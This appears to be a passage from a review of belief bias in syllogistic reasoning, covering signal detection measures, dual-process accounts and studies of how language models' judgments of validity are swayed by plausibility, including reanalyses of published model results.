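They checked whether the spreads were equal in a further experiment without confidence ratings. Online participants had to find the one valid argument among two, three or four in some trials, and the one invalid argument in others. If the spreads are equal, both tasks should be equally hard. With two, three and four arguments, people found the valid one 64%, 43% and 38% of the time, and the invalid one 60%, 43% and 34% of the time. The problems were abstract, so the experiment tested the measure but not the effect of belief.

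### Who loses sensitivity, and when

An average near zero can hide people whom belief affects in different ways. Trippas and colleagues looked again at one large study in which 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with a tempting wrong answer. For instance, if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how long do 5 workers need to make 5 widgets? Many people say 5 days, but each worker takes 100 days to make one widget. Trippas and colleagues called the 111 people who solved at least one problem "analytic" and the 71 who solved none "intuitive":

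| | d', believable | d', unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Intuitive | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Analytic reasoners were clearly less sensitive when conclusions were believable. Belief made little difference to intuitive reasoners, whose sensitivity was lower to begin with. When the groups are weighted by size, sensitivity in this study is still about 0.26 higher for unbelievable conclusions, so the average does not show the cancelling of opposite effects that Trippas and colleagues suggest might occur. The near-zero average across all 22 studies must be partly due to studies where the effect was weaker or absent.

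In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. The effect was absent when people had to answer quickly, and among people with low cognitive capacity. This fits the idea that belief changes how people reason about an argument when they have the time and ability to work on it, but may otherwise only change which answer they favor.

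A person who picks the stronger of two arguments doesn't need a cut-off for calling an argument valid. Trippas, Verde and Handley used this to remove response bias in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. In two experiments, they showed people two syllogisms at once, asked which was valid, and found no belief bias. In a third, people could view only one set of premises at a time, and belief affected their choices. Direct comparison may have helped people attend to the arguments' structure, in which case the method did more than remove the cut-off.

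### A lower standard or a stronger impression

Even if sensitivity stays the same, people could accept believable conclusions more often for two reasons. They may demand less of an argument whose conclusion they believe, or such an argument may seem stronger to them. Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, show that researchers cannot tell these apart with the standard model. In the earlier example, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to −1 raised acceptance to .977 and .841. Leaving the cut-off at 0.5 and making every believable argument seem 1.5 units stronger gives the same rates. Researchers who report a change of cut-off are therefore assuming that the cut-off, and not the apparent strength of the arguments, changed. Singmann and Kellen doubt this assumption because people in other experiments tend not to change their cut-off from one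 item to the next.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to avoid this problem in two experiments with 117 students. Their syllogisms linked pairs such as beers and drinks with a nonsense word ("No beers are krabbers"), so that students could have prior beliefs about the conclusion but few about the premises. In the first experiment, 38 students judged both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the second, 40 other students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones.

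Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if belief makes arguments seem stronger, a group that sees only believable conclusions will find every argument stronger and should raise its cut-off to match, so belief bias should disappear. But the group with believable conclusions still accepted more arguments (82% of valid and 58% of invalid ones) than the group with unbelievable conclusions (75% and 34%). The figures were similar when the same students judged both kinds (83% and 56% for believable conclusions, 71% and 37% for unbelievable ones).

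The students first chose "valid" or "invalid", then rated their confidence. Earlier ROCs from this procedure had a kink where the two answers meet, so the model treats the choice and the rating as separate steps, with some noise between them. Requiring sensitivity to be the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions hardly worsened the model's fit in either experiment, but requiring the same cut-off worsened it greatly. The journal version, *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019), concludes that people need less evidence to accept a conclusion they believe.

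The argument depends on each group adjusting its cut-off to the problems it saw. People may instead have a fixed idea of what a convincing argument is like. All the students also started with the same four abstract practice problems, which could have given both groups a common standard. A model in which belief makes arguments seem stronger also fitted the first experiment acceptably. In the second experiment, the raw rates give a d' of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, so the finding of equal sensitivity depends on the model that Stephens and colleagues fitted to the full ROCs.

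### Different faults, different remedies

Someone who relies on a checker, human or machine, doesn't need to know whether belief changes the checker's standards or its impression of an argument. If the checker is too lenient about believable conclusions by a constant amount, requiring stronger evidence for them corrects the error in either case. The reader in the worked example accepts 84% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 reduces this to 31%, but the reader then rejects 31% of the valid ones instead of 2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common invalid arguments are and how much harm they do.

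A checker that has lost sensitivity needs a better way to judge arguments, or someone else has to check them. People in the first 1983 experiment had a d' of zero for believable conclusions, so being stricter about those conclusions would have made them reject more valid and invalid arguments in equal proportion.

Experiments on language models, using tasks unrelated to syllogisms, show that the two faults respond differently to correction. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether models can tell when an action is warranted. On one benchmark, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely acted even when it should have and the other acted on most examples. Their accuracy scores alone don't show that these models need opposite corrections.

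Dong and colleagues then tried to change four models that were too reluctant to act. They pushed a copy of each model towards "yes" by altering its internal activity, and trained the original to imitate the copy. This moved the cut-off without significantly changing sensitivity, and raised accuracy by one to five percentage points. When they instead trained the models on correct answers, sensitivity rose, the cut-off moved close to where it should be, and accuracy improved by 17 to 24 points. But the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

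A model can have the information it needs and still give answers with poor sensitivity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the texts well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. A misplaced cut-off cannot cause that reversal, because moving it affects both kinds of text alike. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages. Anyone who retrains a checker on one kind of material therefore has to measure its sensitivity again on the others.

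## Dual-process accounts and the order of belief and logic

Sensitivity and response bias describe which arguments a person accepts, but not how the person decides. Someone who wrongly rejects the whale argument may have disbelieved the conclusion at once and never considered the premises. Or they may have seen that the conclusion follows and rejected it anyway because they didn't believe it. The order matters to anyone who reads the person's reasoning, because reasons that come after the answer may only defend it.

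Psychologists mostly discuss the order of belief and logic in terms of dual-process theories, which go back to Wason and Evans's work in 1975 and distinguish two types of thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define Type 1 thinking as autonomous. It starts whenever something triggers it and demands little working memory. Type 2 thinking needs working memory and lets people keep a supposition separate from what they believe, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. For example, a reader who knows that whales swim needs decoupling to suppose that all mammals walk. Type 1 thinking is usually faster, but speed is not part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich also reject the common idea that Type 1 thinking causes all errors and Type 2 thinking always gives the right answer.

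### Belief first, deliberation second

Evans and Stanovich hold a serial account, in which Type 1 thinking supplies a default answer that Type 2 thinking may then change. For a syllogism, the default is to accept a believable conclusion and reject an unbelievable one. People who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

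Deliberation can be biased too. *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning* (Stupple and Ball, 2008) describes Evans's selective processing model, a version of the serial account in which people who deliberate build only one mental model of the premises. They look for a model that confirms the conclusion if they believe it, and for one that refutes it if they don't. When the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out, both kinds of model exist, so people can find whichever they look for. This would explain why belief affects judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones.

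The main early evidence came from experiments with time pressure. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) required people to judge each syllogism within ten seconds. These people showed more belief bias and lower logical accuracy than people with no time limit. De Neys found the same when people had to hold something else in memory. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions had simply made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and guessing would have reduced belief bias as well as accuracy.

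But a harder task can produce this pattern without any switch between types of thinking. Suppose a reader has a d' of 2, and their cut-off is half a unit below the midpoint between the two curves when the conclusion is believable and half a unit above it when the conclusion is unbelievable. This reader answers 81% of problems correctly and accepts believable conclusions 24 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones. If hurrying halves d' to 1 but leaves the cut-offs where they are, accuracy drops to 67% and the gap grows to 34 points. The gap grows because more arguments now fall between the two cut-offs, where belief decides the answer.

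Time limits also provide little evidence about whether people think of the belief-based or the logical answer first. Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that a correct answer may take longer because people who give it start deliberating straight away, without first thinking of the belief-based answer.

The serial account also implies that people with enough capacity should be able to hold back their beliefs when told to reason logically. Evans and Stanovich cite a study in which people of higher cognitive ability resisted belief bias better, but only when instructed to reason logically. However, Evans, Handley and Bacon found in *Reasoning under time pressure* that people drew fewer inferences from "if" statements they disbelieved, and that telling them to assume the premises did not reduce this effect, though a benefit confined to the ablest participants might not show in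 an average.

### Belief and logic at the same time

The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed instead that an associative process and a rule-based process run in parallel. Both usually work toward an answer, and they conflict when belief and logic disagree. Stupple and Ball saw that this account makes a distinctive prediction that people should take longer over incongruent problems, because they have a conflict to resolve.

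Forty-eight undergraduates read 16 syllogisms on a screen that hid the premises and the conclusion. Clicking on a sentence revealed it until the mouse moved away, so the computer could record how long people spent on each part. People looked at the premises for longer when validity and believability conflicted than when they agreed (p = .003 for the interaction between the two). The difference was clear for valid arguments but not statistically significant for invalid ones. Ball and colleagues had seen the same trend in a 2006 eye-movement study, but their valid and invalid problems also differed in how their premises were arranged.

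Believability alone made no difference to the time people spent on the premises. This counts somewhat against selective scrutiny, which implies that people examine the premises more when they disbelieve the conclusion. People also spent longer on invalid problems than on valid ones. The parallel account does not by itself predict this difference, which fits better with misinterpreted necessity, in which people try logic before they fall back on belief.

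Stupple and Ball favour the parallel account, though they have to assume that people wait for the slower process to finish, because otherwise people would nearly always give the faster, belief-based answer. Their data are also compatible with a serial account. Someone who first rejects the whale argument, then deliberates and finds that the conclusion follows, also has to resolve a conflict and would also take longer. *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011) later used response times to support the selective processing model. The study divided people into three groups by how often they gave the logical answer, and the least logical and most belief-biased group answered rapidly. An average response time can therefore combine people who struggle with a conflict and people who hardly deliberate.

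Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011) added believability judgments to the usual task of judging validity. They used a very simple form of argument, modus ponens (if p, then q; p; therefore q), and asked people to judge whether the conclusion was valid on half of the trials and whether it was believable on the other half. People made more errors in judging believability, and took longer, when validity conflicted with it. If belief supplied a quick default and logic arrived later, validity should not have interfered with these judgments.

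Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, explain this with a parallel account in which the simpler judgment finishes first and interferes with the other. Making the logic harder should then reverse the effect. Their first experiment, with 45 students, compared modus ponens with the harder modus tollens (if p, then q; not q; therefore not p). In one problem, the rule was that if a child is happy, it cries. Given a happy child, it follows that the child cries, which is valid but unbelievable. A second experiment gave 84 other students simple and complex syllogisms. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people lost when logic and belief disagreed:

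| | Loss when judging belief | Loss when judging logic |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 30 | 24 |
| Modus tollens | 24 | 17 |
| Simple syllogisms | 14 | 18 |
| Complex syllogisms | 9 | 21 |

For modus ponens, logic interfered with judgments of belief significantly more than belief interfered with judgments of logic. For complex syllogisms, the reverse was true, and for arguments of intermediate complexity the difference was not significant. A serial account explains the result for complex syllogisms just as well, so the evidence for parallel processing is that people did worse at judging belief when logic conflicted with it.

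Those losses do not show that people reason logically without being asked. In both experiments, the instruction to judge logic or belief appeared only with the conclusion. Participants had already read at least one premise without knowing which judgment they would make, so they had a reason to prepare for both. Response times in the first experiment also showed no sign that logic interfered with belief more than belief interfered with logic.

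### Fast answers that are already logical

De Neys goes further than the parallel account requires by arguing that some logical answers are intuitive. Bago and De Neys tested this by asking participants to answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and then, after seeing the problem again, with as much time as they liked. The syllogisms were as simple as the ones about whales and roses. If a serial account is correct, people whose final answer to an incongruent problem is right should usually have given the wrong answer first.

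Bago and De Neys ran four online experiments, with 101, 104, 99 and 115 people, to make sure that the first answer was intuitive. In the first they only told people to be quick. In the second, people had three seconds once the conclusion appeared, about as long as a separate group had needed just to read it and click. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots until they had given their first answer, which occupied working memory. The fourth experiment combined the deadline with the dots. These are the averages for syllogisms:

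| | Right both times | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruent | 42.3% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Congruent | 73.0% | 17.9% | 4.8% | 4.3% |

Of the correct final answers to incongruent syllogisms, 87.6% had also been the person's first answer. On a probability task, the figure was 74.8%. Neither figure is strong evidence of logical intuition, because people rarely changed any answer, right or wrong. If nobody ever changed an answer, both figures would be 100%, even for people who guessed.

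A better test is to average accuracy over congruent and incongruent problems. Someone who goes by belief gains as much on the congruent problems as they lose on the incongruent ones, and someone who guesses averages 50% on both, so any mixture of the two averages 50%. First answers averaged about 62%, so something related to validity influenced them. Unlimited time added very little, since final answers averaged about 63%. First answers averaged 58% with instructions alone and 63% with both the deadline and the dots, so pressure did not make them worse. If slow deliberation had produced the correct first answers, the extra demands should have lowered accuracy.

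Two features of the method call for some caution about the 63%. Bago and De Neys discarded trials on which people missed the deadline or forgot the dots (16.7% of trials in the fourth experiment), and these may have been the trials people struggled with most. The premises also appeared one at a time, for two seconds each, before the conclusion, so people could start reasoning before the three seconds began. Remembering the dots would have hindered this but may not have prevented it.

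People who kept their first answer were very confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who changed their minds had been less confident from the start and took longer to give their second answer. Bago and De Neys propose that belief and simple logic both produce intuitions, and that people's performance depends on how strong each intuition is.

In *Logical intuition is not really about logic*, Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues object that these quick judgments track surface features that tend to go with validity. They reinterpret the interference with belief judgments that Handley had helped to discover. The problems about children show how surface features could lead to correct answers. Suppose the rule is that if a child is happy, the child is crying. Every valid conclusion in these problems then pairs happy with crying or sad with laughing, and every invalid one breaks up these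 pairs. A person could judge them all correctly by noticing the pairs, without understanding that "if" works in only one direction. The same person would accept that a crying child must be happy, which does not follow from the rule.

Bago and De Neys's syllogisms have a similar weakness. The researchers made valid problems invalid by swapping the second premise with the conclusion, so a valid conclusion repeated the end of the first premise ("have four legs") and an invalid one did not. Quick judgments based on such features are useful when those features correlate with validity, but they will mislead people about an argument that only looks valid.

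### Whether there are two kinds of thinking

Some critics see no need for two processes. Evans and Stanovich quote several of them and reply. Osman (2004) argued that single-system accounts fit the same evidence. Keren and Schul (2009) objected to unclear concepts and questionable methods. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so belief bias is a conflict between two rules. They also doubted that the features said to distinguish the two types occur together. Six contrasts, such as fast versus slow, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory permits only two.

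Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist requires all the contrasts to occur together, and that following rules is compatible with having two mechanisms. They concede that a conflict between belief and logic shows only that two things influence the answer, not that two processes produce it. Their evidence for two processes comes from the effects of time pressure and memory load, differences in ability, and brain imaging, which shows that regions linked to executive control are active when people override belief. The worked example with d' weakens the argument from time pressure. The imaging results are harder to explain with a single process, although such a process might also need more control when the tempting answer is wrong.

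In 2023 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article by De Neys with 34 commentaries. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, attacks what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce the answer that people usually credit to deliberation. One of his arguments is that the early results on time pressure and memory load have often failed to replicate or have turned out small. (The average effect he cites, an increase of 3.1% in cooperative choices, comes from studies of cooperation and not of logic.)

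Another problem is how people know when to deliberate. If they can reach the logical answer only by deliberating, they cannot notice that it conflicts with belief until they have done so, so the conflict cannot prompt them to start. Two competing intuitions, one logical and one based on belief, would avoid this problem because people could notice the conflict before deliberating.

Several commentators accepted part of the argument. Dewey argues that exclusivity is coherent as a claim about which answer people select. In this version, intuition might suggest the logical answer, but only deliberation could lead a person to choose it. The quick correct answers in *Fast logic?* count against this version as well, provided that people had not begun to deliberate. In *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023) find abundant evidence for exclusivity in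 research on how people work out what others think, so exclusivity may hold for some abilities and not others.

Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, raises a problem for nearly all experiments on belief bias. They measure how one process interferes with another, which shows little about how the second works on its own. A person who fails the whale problem may reason well about an argument of the same form that uses nonsense words.

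Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), who had earlier argued that belief bias is a response bias, see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation. They would treat reasoning as a decision based on several cues and explain the results with existing decision models. Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, keeps the distinction but proposes that intuitive processes start, generate and sustain deliberation.

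### What each account predicts about written reasoning

These theories are about people, and applying them to a language model's reasoning trace is an analogy. A trace does not automatically count as a second system, since the same network writes both the trace and the answer. Writing out steps also does not guarantee that the model keeps the premises apart from what it learned in training. Evans and Stanovich call this separation decoupling, and a long trace can lack it. Frankish's proposal may be the closest match, since a single mechanism also produces a trace in many small steps.

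If a model worked as the serial account describes, it would lean towards "invalid" for the whale problem before writing anything. In the trace, it would then either correct that answer or justify it, perhaps with a pedantic objection to a premise. For the rose problem, the model might describe one situation that fits the conclusion and stop there. The overseer would see mistakes that mostly favour what the model already believes.

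The trace would probably not name belief as the cause of a wrong answer. Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who gave belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer, although most people can explain how they reached a correct one. Beliefs might still appear in the trace as reasons, just as people in the 1983 study cited irrelevant information.

On the parallel account, a trace for an incongruent problem should contain signs of conflict, such as a statement that the conclusion follows, an objection that whales do not walk, and perhaps some back and forth between the two. It should also usually be longer than a trace for a congruent problem of the same form. The results on judging belief suggest another test. A model that has just read two simple premises about whales should make more mistakes when asked only whether whales walk in reality. With complicated premises, this interference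 should shrink, and belief should disrupt judgments of validity more.

If some logical answers are intuitive, the model might reach the answer "valid" before it writes anything, and then produce a sound but post-hoc argument. Removing the trace would then reduce accuracy only slightly on simple problems. But if the early answer came from surface features, the model would also accept invalid arguments that resemble valid ones, and it might justify them in equally orderly steps.

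A single-process theory predicts no fixed order. Belief and logical form would both be cues, and the balance between them could shift gradually as the model wrote.

An overseer cannot reliably tell these possibilities apart by reading the trace, because a short, correct derivation about whales fits all of them. Bago and De Neys had to collect people's first answers separately to learn which came first. Researchers can do something similar with a model by asking for its answer before it writes any reasoning.

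## Language models judging syllogisms

The best-known early comparison of people and language models on such problems recorded only the models' answers, with no written reasoning. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same three tasks to people and to five models: Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The 2024 journal version added newer models.

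The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The second was to judge syllogisms. The third was Wason's card puzzle, with either arbitrary rules or realistic ones. (Rules about who may drink alcohol are the classic realistic example.)

On the puddles task, people and models were nearly always right, and content made no significant difference to their accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. People, GPT-3.5 and the two larger versions of PaLM 2 mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and their judgments depended more on validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla's and the medium-sized PaLM 2's judgments depended mainly on content, whether or not the conclusion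 was believable.

On the card puzzle, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models also did better with realistic rules, although for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. They generally solved more of the puzzles than people did. When people made mistakes, they tended to pick the two cards that the rule names, while models more often picked a card on which the "if" part of the rule is false. Models and people can therefore show similar content effects but make different mistakes, which is a reason not to infer a shared process from similar accuracy.

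Models were less confident about the syllogisms that people took longer to judge, even after controlling for the kind of problem and whether the answer was right. This is some evidence of a closer resemblance between models and people, but the association was only just significant (p < .05).

How often the models answered "valid" depended partly on how the experimenters extracted an answer. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, after correcting for how likely each answer was regardless of the problem. Without that correction, several models called every argument valid. The other models still showed content effects without it, so the correction did not create those effects.

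Lampinen and colleagues suggest two causes for the effect. Models may copy the faulty inferences in human writing, or they may learn that believable statements are more common in text and so favour them. They also argue that a single network can produce both biased and logical answers, so a second system may be unnecessary. Their larger models were more accurate overall but not always less affected by content.

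### A gap that mixes belief with caution

A later study, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on congruent problems than on incongruent ones. The gap ranged from 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to less than 1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Two other models did better on the incongruent problems. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, which Alibaba trained to write long traces, had a gap of 28 points, so reasoning at length seems to give little protection against belief bias.

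What the gap measures depends on the mix of problems. With equal numbers of all four kinds, Rotello and Heit's algebra applies:

gap = ½[(H_B − H_U) + (F_B − F_U)]

As before, H and F are the shares of valid and invalid arguments accepted, so the gap measures the effect of belief on acceptance, not sensitivity. The study defends its measure by arguing that one-word answers avoid the concerns about curved ROCs. But a model that gives one-word answers still has a cut-off, and the experimenters have less information about where it is.

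The 160 syllogisms were unevenly divided among the four kinds. The researchers started from 40 arguments and made three more versions of each, one with nonsense words ("All blargs are zimons"), one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Half the syllogisms therefore have conclusions that nobody could believe or disbelieve, and the study counts these as unbelievable.

The published totals are enough to work out the rest. There are 76 valid and 84 invalid items, 38 believable conclusions, and 82 congruent items. If x items are valid and believable, then 38 − x are invalid and believable, which leaves 46 + x that are invalid and not believable. The congruent items number x + 46 + x = 82, so x is 18. Each nonsense version keeps the validity of its original, so half of the valid items and half of the invalid ones are nonsense:

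| | Believable | Unbelievable | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| **Invalid** | 20 | 22 | 42 |

Of the 78 "incongruent" items, 38 are valid arguments about made-up things such as blargs, so there is no prior belief for the logic to conflict with. Including them also makes 74% of the incongruent items valid, while 78% of the congruent items are invalid. A program with no beliefs that answered "invalid" every time would get 78% of the congruent items right and 26% of the incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points.

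More generally, a model that ignores belief, and accepts a share H of all valid items and F of all invalid ones, has a gap of

0.524 × (1 − H − F)

The published precision and recall of each model determine its H and F, so it is possible to calculate how large a gap the model would have had if it had ignored belief but accepted the same overall shares of valid and invalid arguments:

| | Published gap | Gap if it ignored belief | Remainder |
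|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 10.9 |

Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, mainly because it rarely called any argument valid. It accepted only 16% of valid arguments, and it gave the same verdict on an argument and its nonsense version 92% of the time, which would be odd for a model that relied on belief. The thinking model's 28-point gap is no evidence of belief bias, since it accepted 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. Gemma 3 27B seemed to have the opposite of belief bias, but it accepted so many arguments of every kind that this alone should have made its gap far more negative than it was, so it probably has the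 ordinary bias.

Across all 14 models, about 7 of the 10.8 points would have appeared without any influence of belief. The remainder averages about 4 points and is positive for 12 models. This average understates the effect because half the items are nonsense. If the models treated the nonsense items as neutral, 4 points across all items would correspond to about 8 on the meaningful arguments. Most of these models seem to have some belief bias, but the published ranking is a poor guide to which have the most.

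The study's claim that the best models are good at logic but struggle to judge plausibility needs the same care. The researchers scored each verdict a second time as if they had asked whether the conclusion was believable, which they had not, and the best models got about 52%. A model that judged validity perfectly would have scored 51%, because validity and the believability label agree on 82 of the 160 items.

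One of the four prompts told the models to think step by step but answer with exactly one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Its results did not differ significantly from those of the plain prompt, which is unsurprising if most of the models had no room to write any steps. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about reasoning traces.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Acceptance rates don't show where belief enters the model's processing. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, which researchers can treat as a point in space. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi looked for directions in that space that correspond to "valid" and to "plausible". They used ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and 1,280 syllogisms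 about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines.

The validity direction at a given layer is the average activation for arguments the model called valid minus the average for arguments it called invalid, with activations recorded just before the model answered. The plausibility direction was computed in the same way from single statements that the model called true or false. Both directions use the model's own verdicts, not the correct answers, because the aim was to capture what the model treats as valid or true.

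To test whether a direction could change the model's answers rather than merely correlate with them, the researchers added the validity direction to the model's activations when it was about to say "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to say "valid". This reversed nearly every verdict when done in late layers but almost none in early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

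The two directions were similar. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models that the paper examines most closely. For comparison, the researchers also found directions for whether a request is harmless and for which of two terms is the broader category. The cosines between these directions and the validity direction were between −0.17 and 0.13.

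At a cosine of 0.6, moving a model's activations along the plausibility direction also moves them 0.6 times as far along the validity direction. As expected, adding the plausibility direction changed judgments of validity. Nine of the ten models had at least one late layer where adding the plausibility direction reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts on arguments, and adding the validity direction reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts on plain statements. In the smallest Qwen3 model, each direction reversed about half of the other task's verdicts.

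This evidence is limited because part of the similarity may be common to approving answers in general. Just before an answer, the activations largely encode the upcoming word, and "true" and "valid" both express approval. The control tasks do not fully rule out this explanation, because neither has an obvious "yes" and "no".

The researchers measured the content effect by averaging the same two differences as in the formula above, using the acceptance rate within each kind of problem. Unequal numbers of items therefore cannot distort it, and a model that ignores belief scores zero however cautious it is. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a cosine higher by 0.1 was associated with a content effect about 5.6 points larger (p = .017). This is moderate evidence that the similarity predicts how the models behave, because the 57 combinations come from only ten models.

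The researchers then tried to separate the model's judgments of validity and plausibility. They subtracted the average activations in the plausibility task from those in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility.

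Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the bias arises because models rarely see valid arguments with false premises in training, since most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. This would make it hard for models to learn to distinguish validity from truth. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this bias, describes related work that traced syllogistic reasoning to a three-stage circuit inside a model and found that other components that encode beliefs can contaminate it. On that evidence, models have some machinery for logical form, but their knowledge can affect how it works.

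### Written arguments that keep the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before they answered. These are the content effects in percentage points:

| | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 1.7 |
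| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.9 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.2 | 2.1 |

Written reasoning reduced the average belief-bias effect from 23 points to 5. The effect shrank in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was already small. Model size mattered less than model family. Without written reasoning, the 4B version of Qwen3 showed a smaller effect than the 32B version of Qwen2.5.

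An unplanned comparison with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that writing out the reasoning itself helps. With the first wording of the step-by-step prompt, the model wrote out its reasoning and accepted 71% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. With two other wordings, it mostly skipped the reasoning despite the instruction and accepted only about 16% of them.

When the models answered directly, their errors differed from those of the people tested in 1983. Believability affected acceptance of valid arguments more than invalid ones in nine of the ten models, and affected both equally in the tenth. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 29% of those with unbelievable ones. In all ten models, d' also appeared higher for believable conclusions, the reverse of the 1983 result, though each estimate rests on a single pair of rates. These models are more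 likely to reject a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, such as the one about walking whales, than to accept an invalid argument with a believable one, such as the one about roses. They may be rejecting the whale argument because of its false premise rather than its conclusion.

The similarity between the two directions was about the same with and without written reasoning (p = .625). Written reasoning therefore seems to help a model get around the confusion without removing it. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the moment before the answer, so they cannot say what happened during the reasoning.

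In some traces, the confusion passes straight into the argument. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give this example of an invalid syllogism that a model approved:

> All cows are mammals. Some mammals are not birds. Therefore, no birds are cows.

The prompt instructed the model to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were realistic. The model called the syllogism a classic valid argument, restated both premises, and concluded that no bird can be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal". The premises include only the weaker claim that some mammals are not birds. That claim would still be true if every cow were a bird, as long as some other mammals, such as dogs, were not.

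The conclusion follows with the extra premise that no birds are mammals, but the model has answered a different question from the one in the prompt. An overseer can find the error by comparing each step of the trace with the given premises, but will probably miss it when reading for plausibility, because the added premise and the conclusion are both true. Maraia and colleagues report that this kind of failure appears consistently when belief and logic conflict, though they do not count how often.

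They do report how much short written reasoning helped overall. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the congruence gap, so 100 means perfect accuracy and no bias. They use equal numbers of the four kinds of problem, which avoids the distortion an imbalance would cause.

| | Answer only | Written reasoning | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 95.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
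| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 96.1 |

Maraia and colleagues present written reasoning as the weakest of their remedies, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues stress how much it helps. Their results agree fairly well for Qwen2.5-7B, which both groups tested. Applying the same score to Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures gives 44 without written reasoning and 76 with it. Mistral-7B, an older model, gained almost nothing from written reasoning. The prompt asked for at most a few sentences, so these results do not show what effect a longer trace would have.

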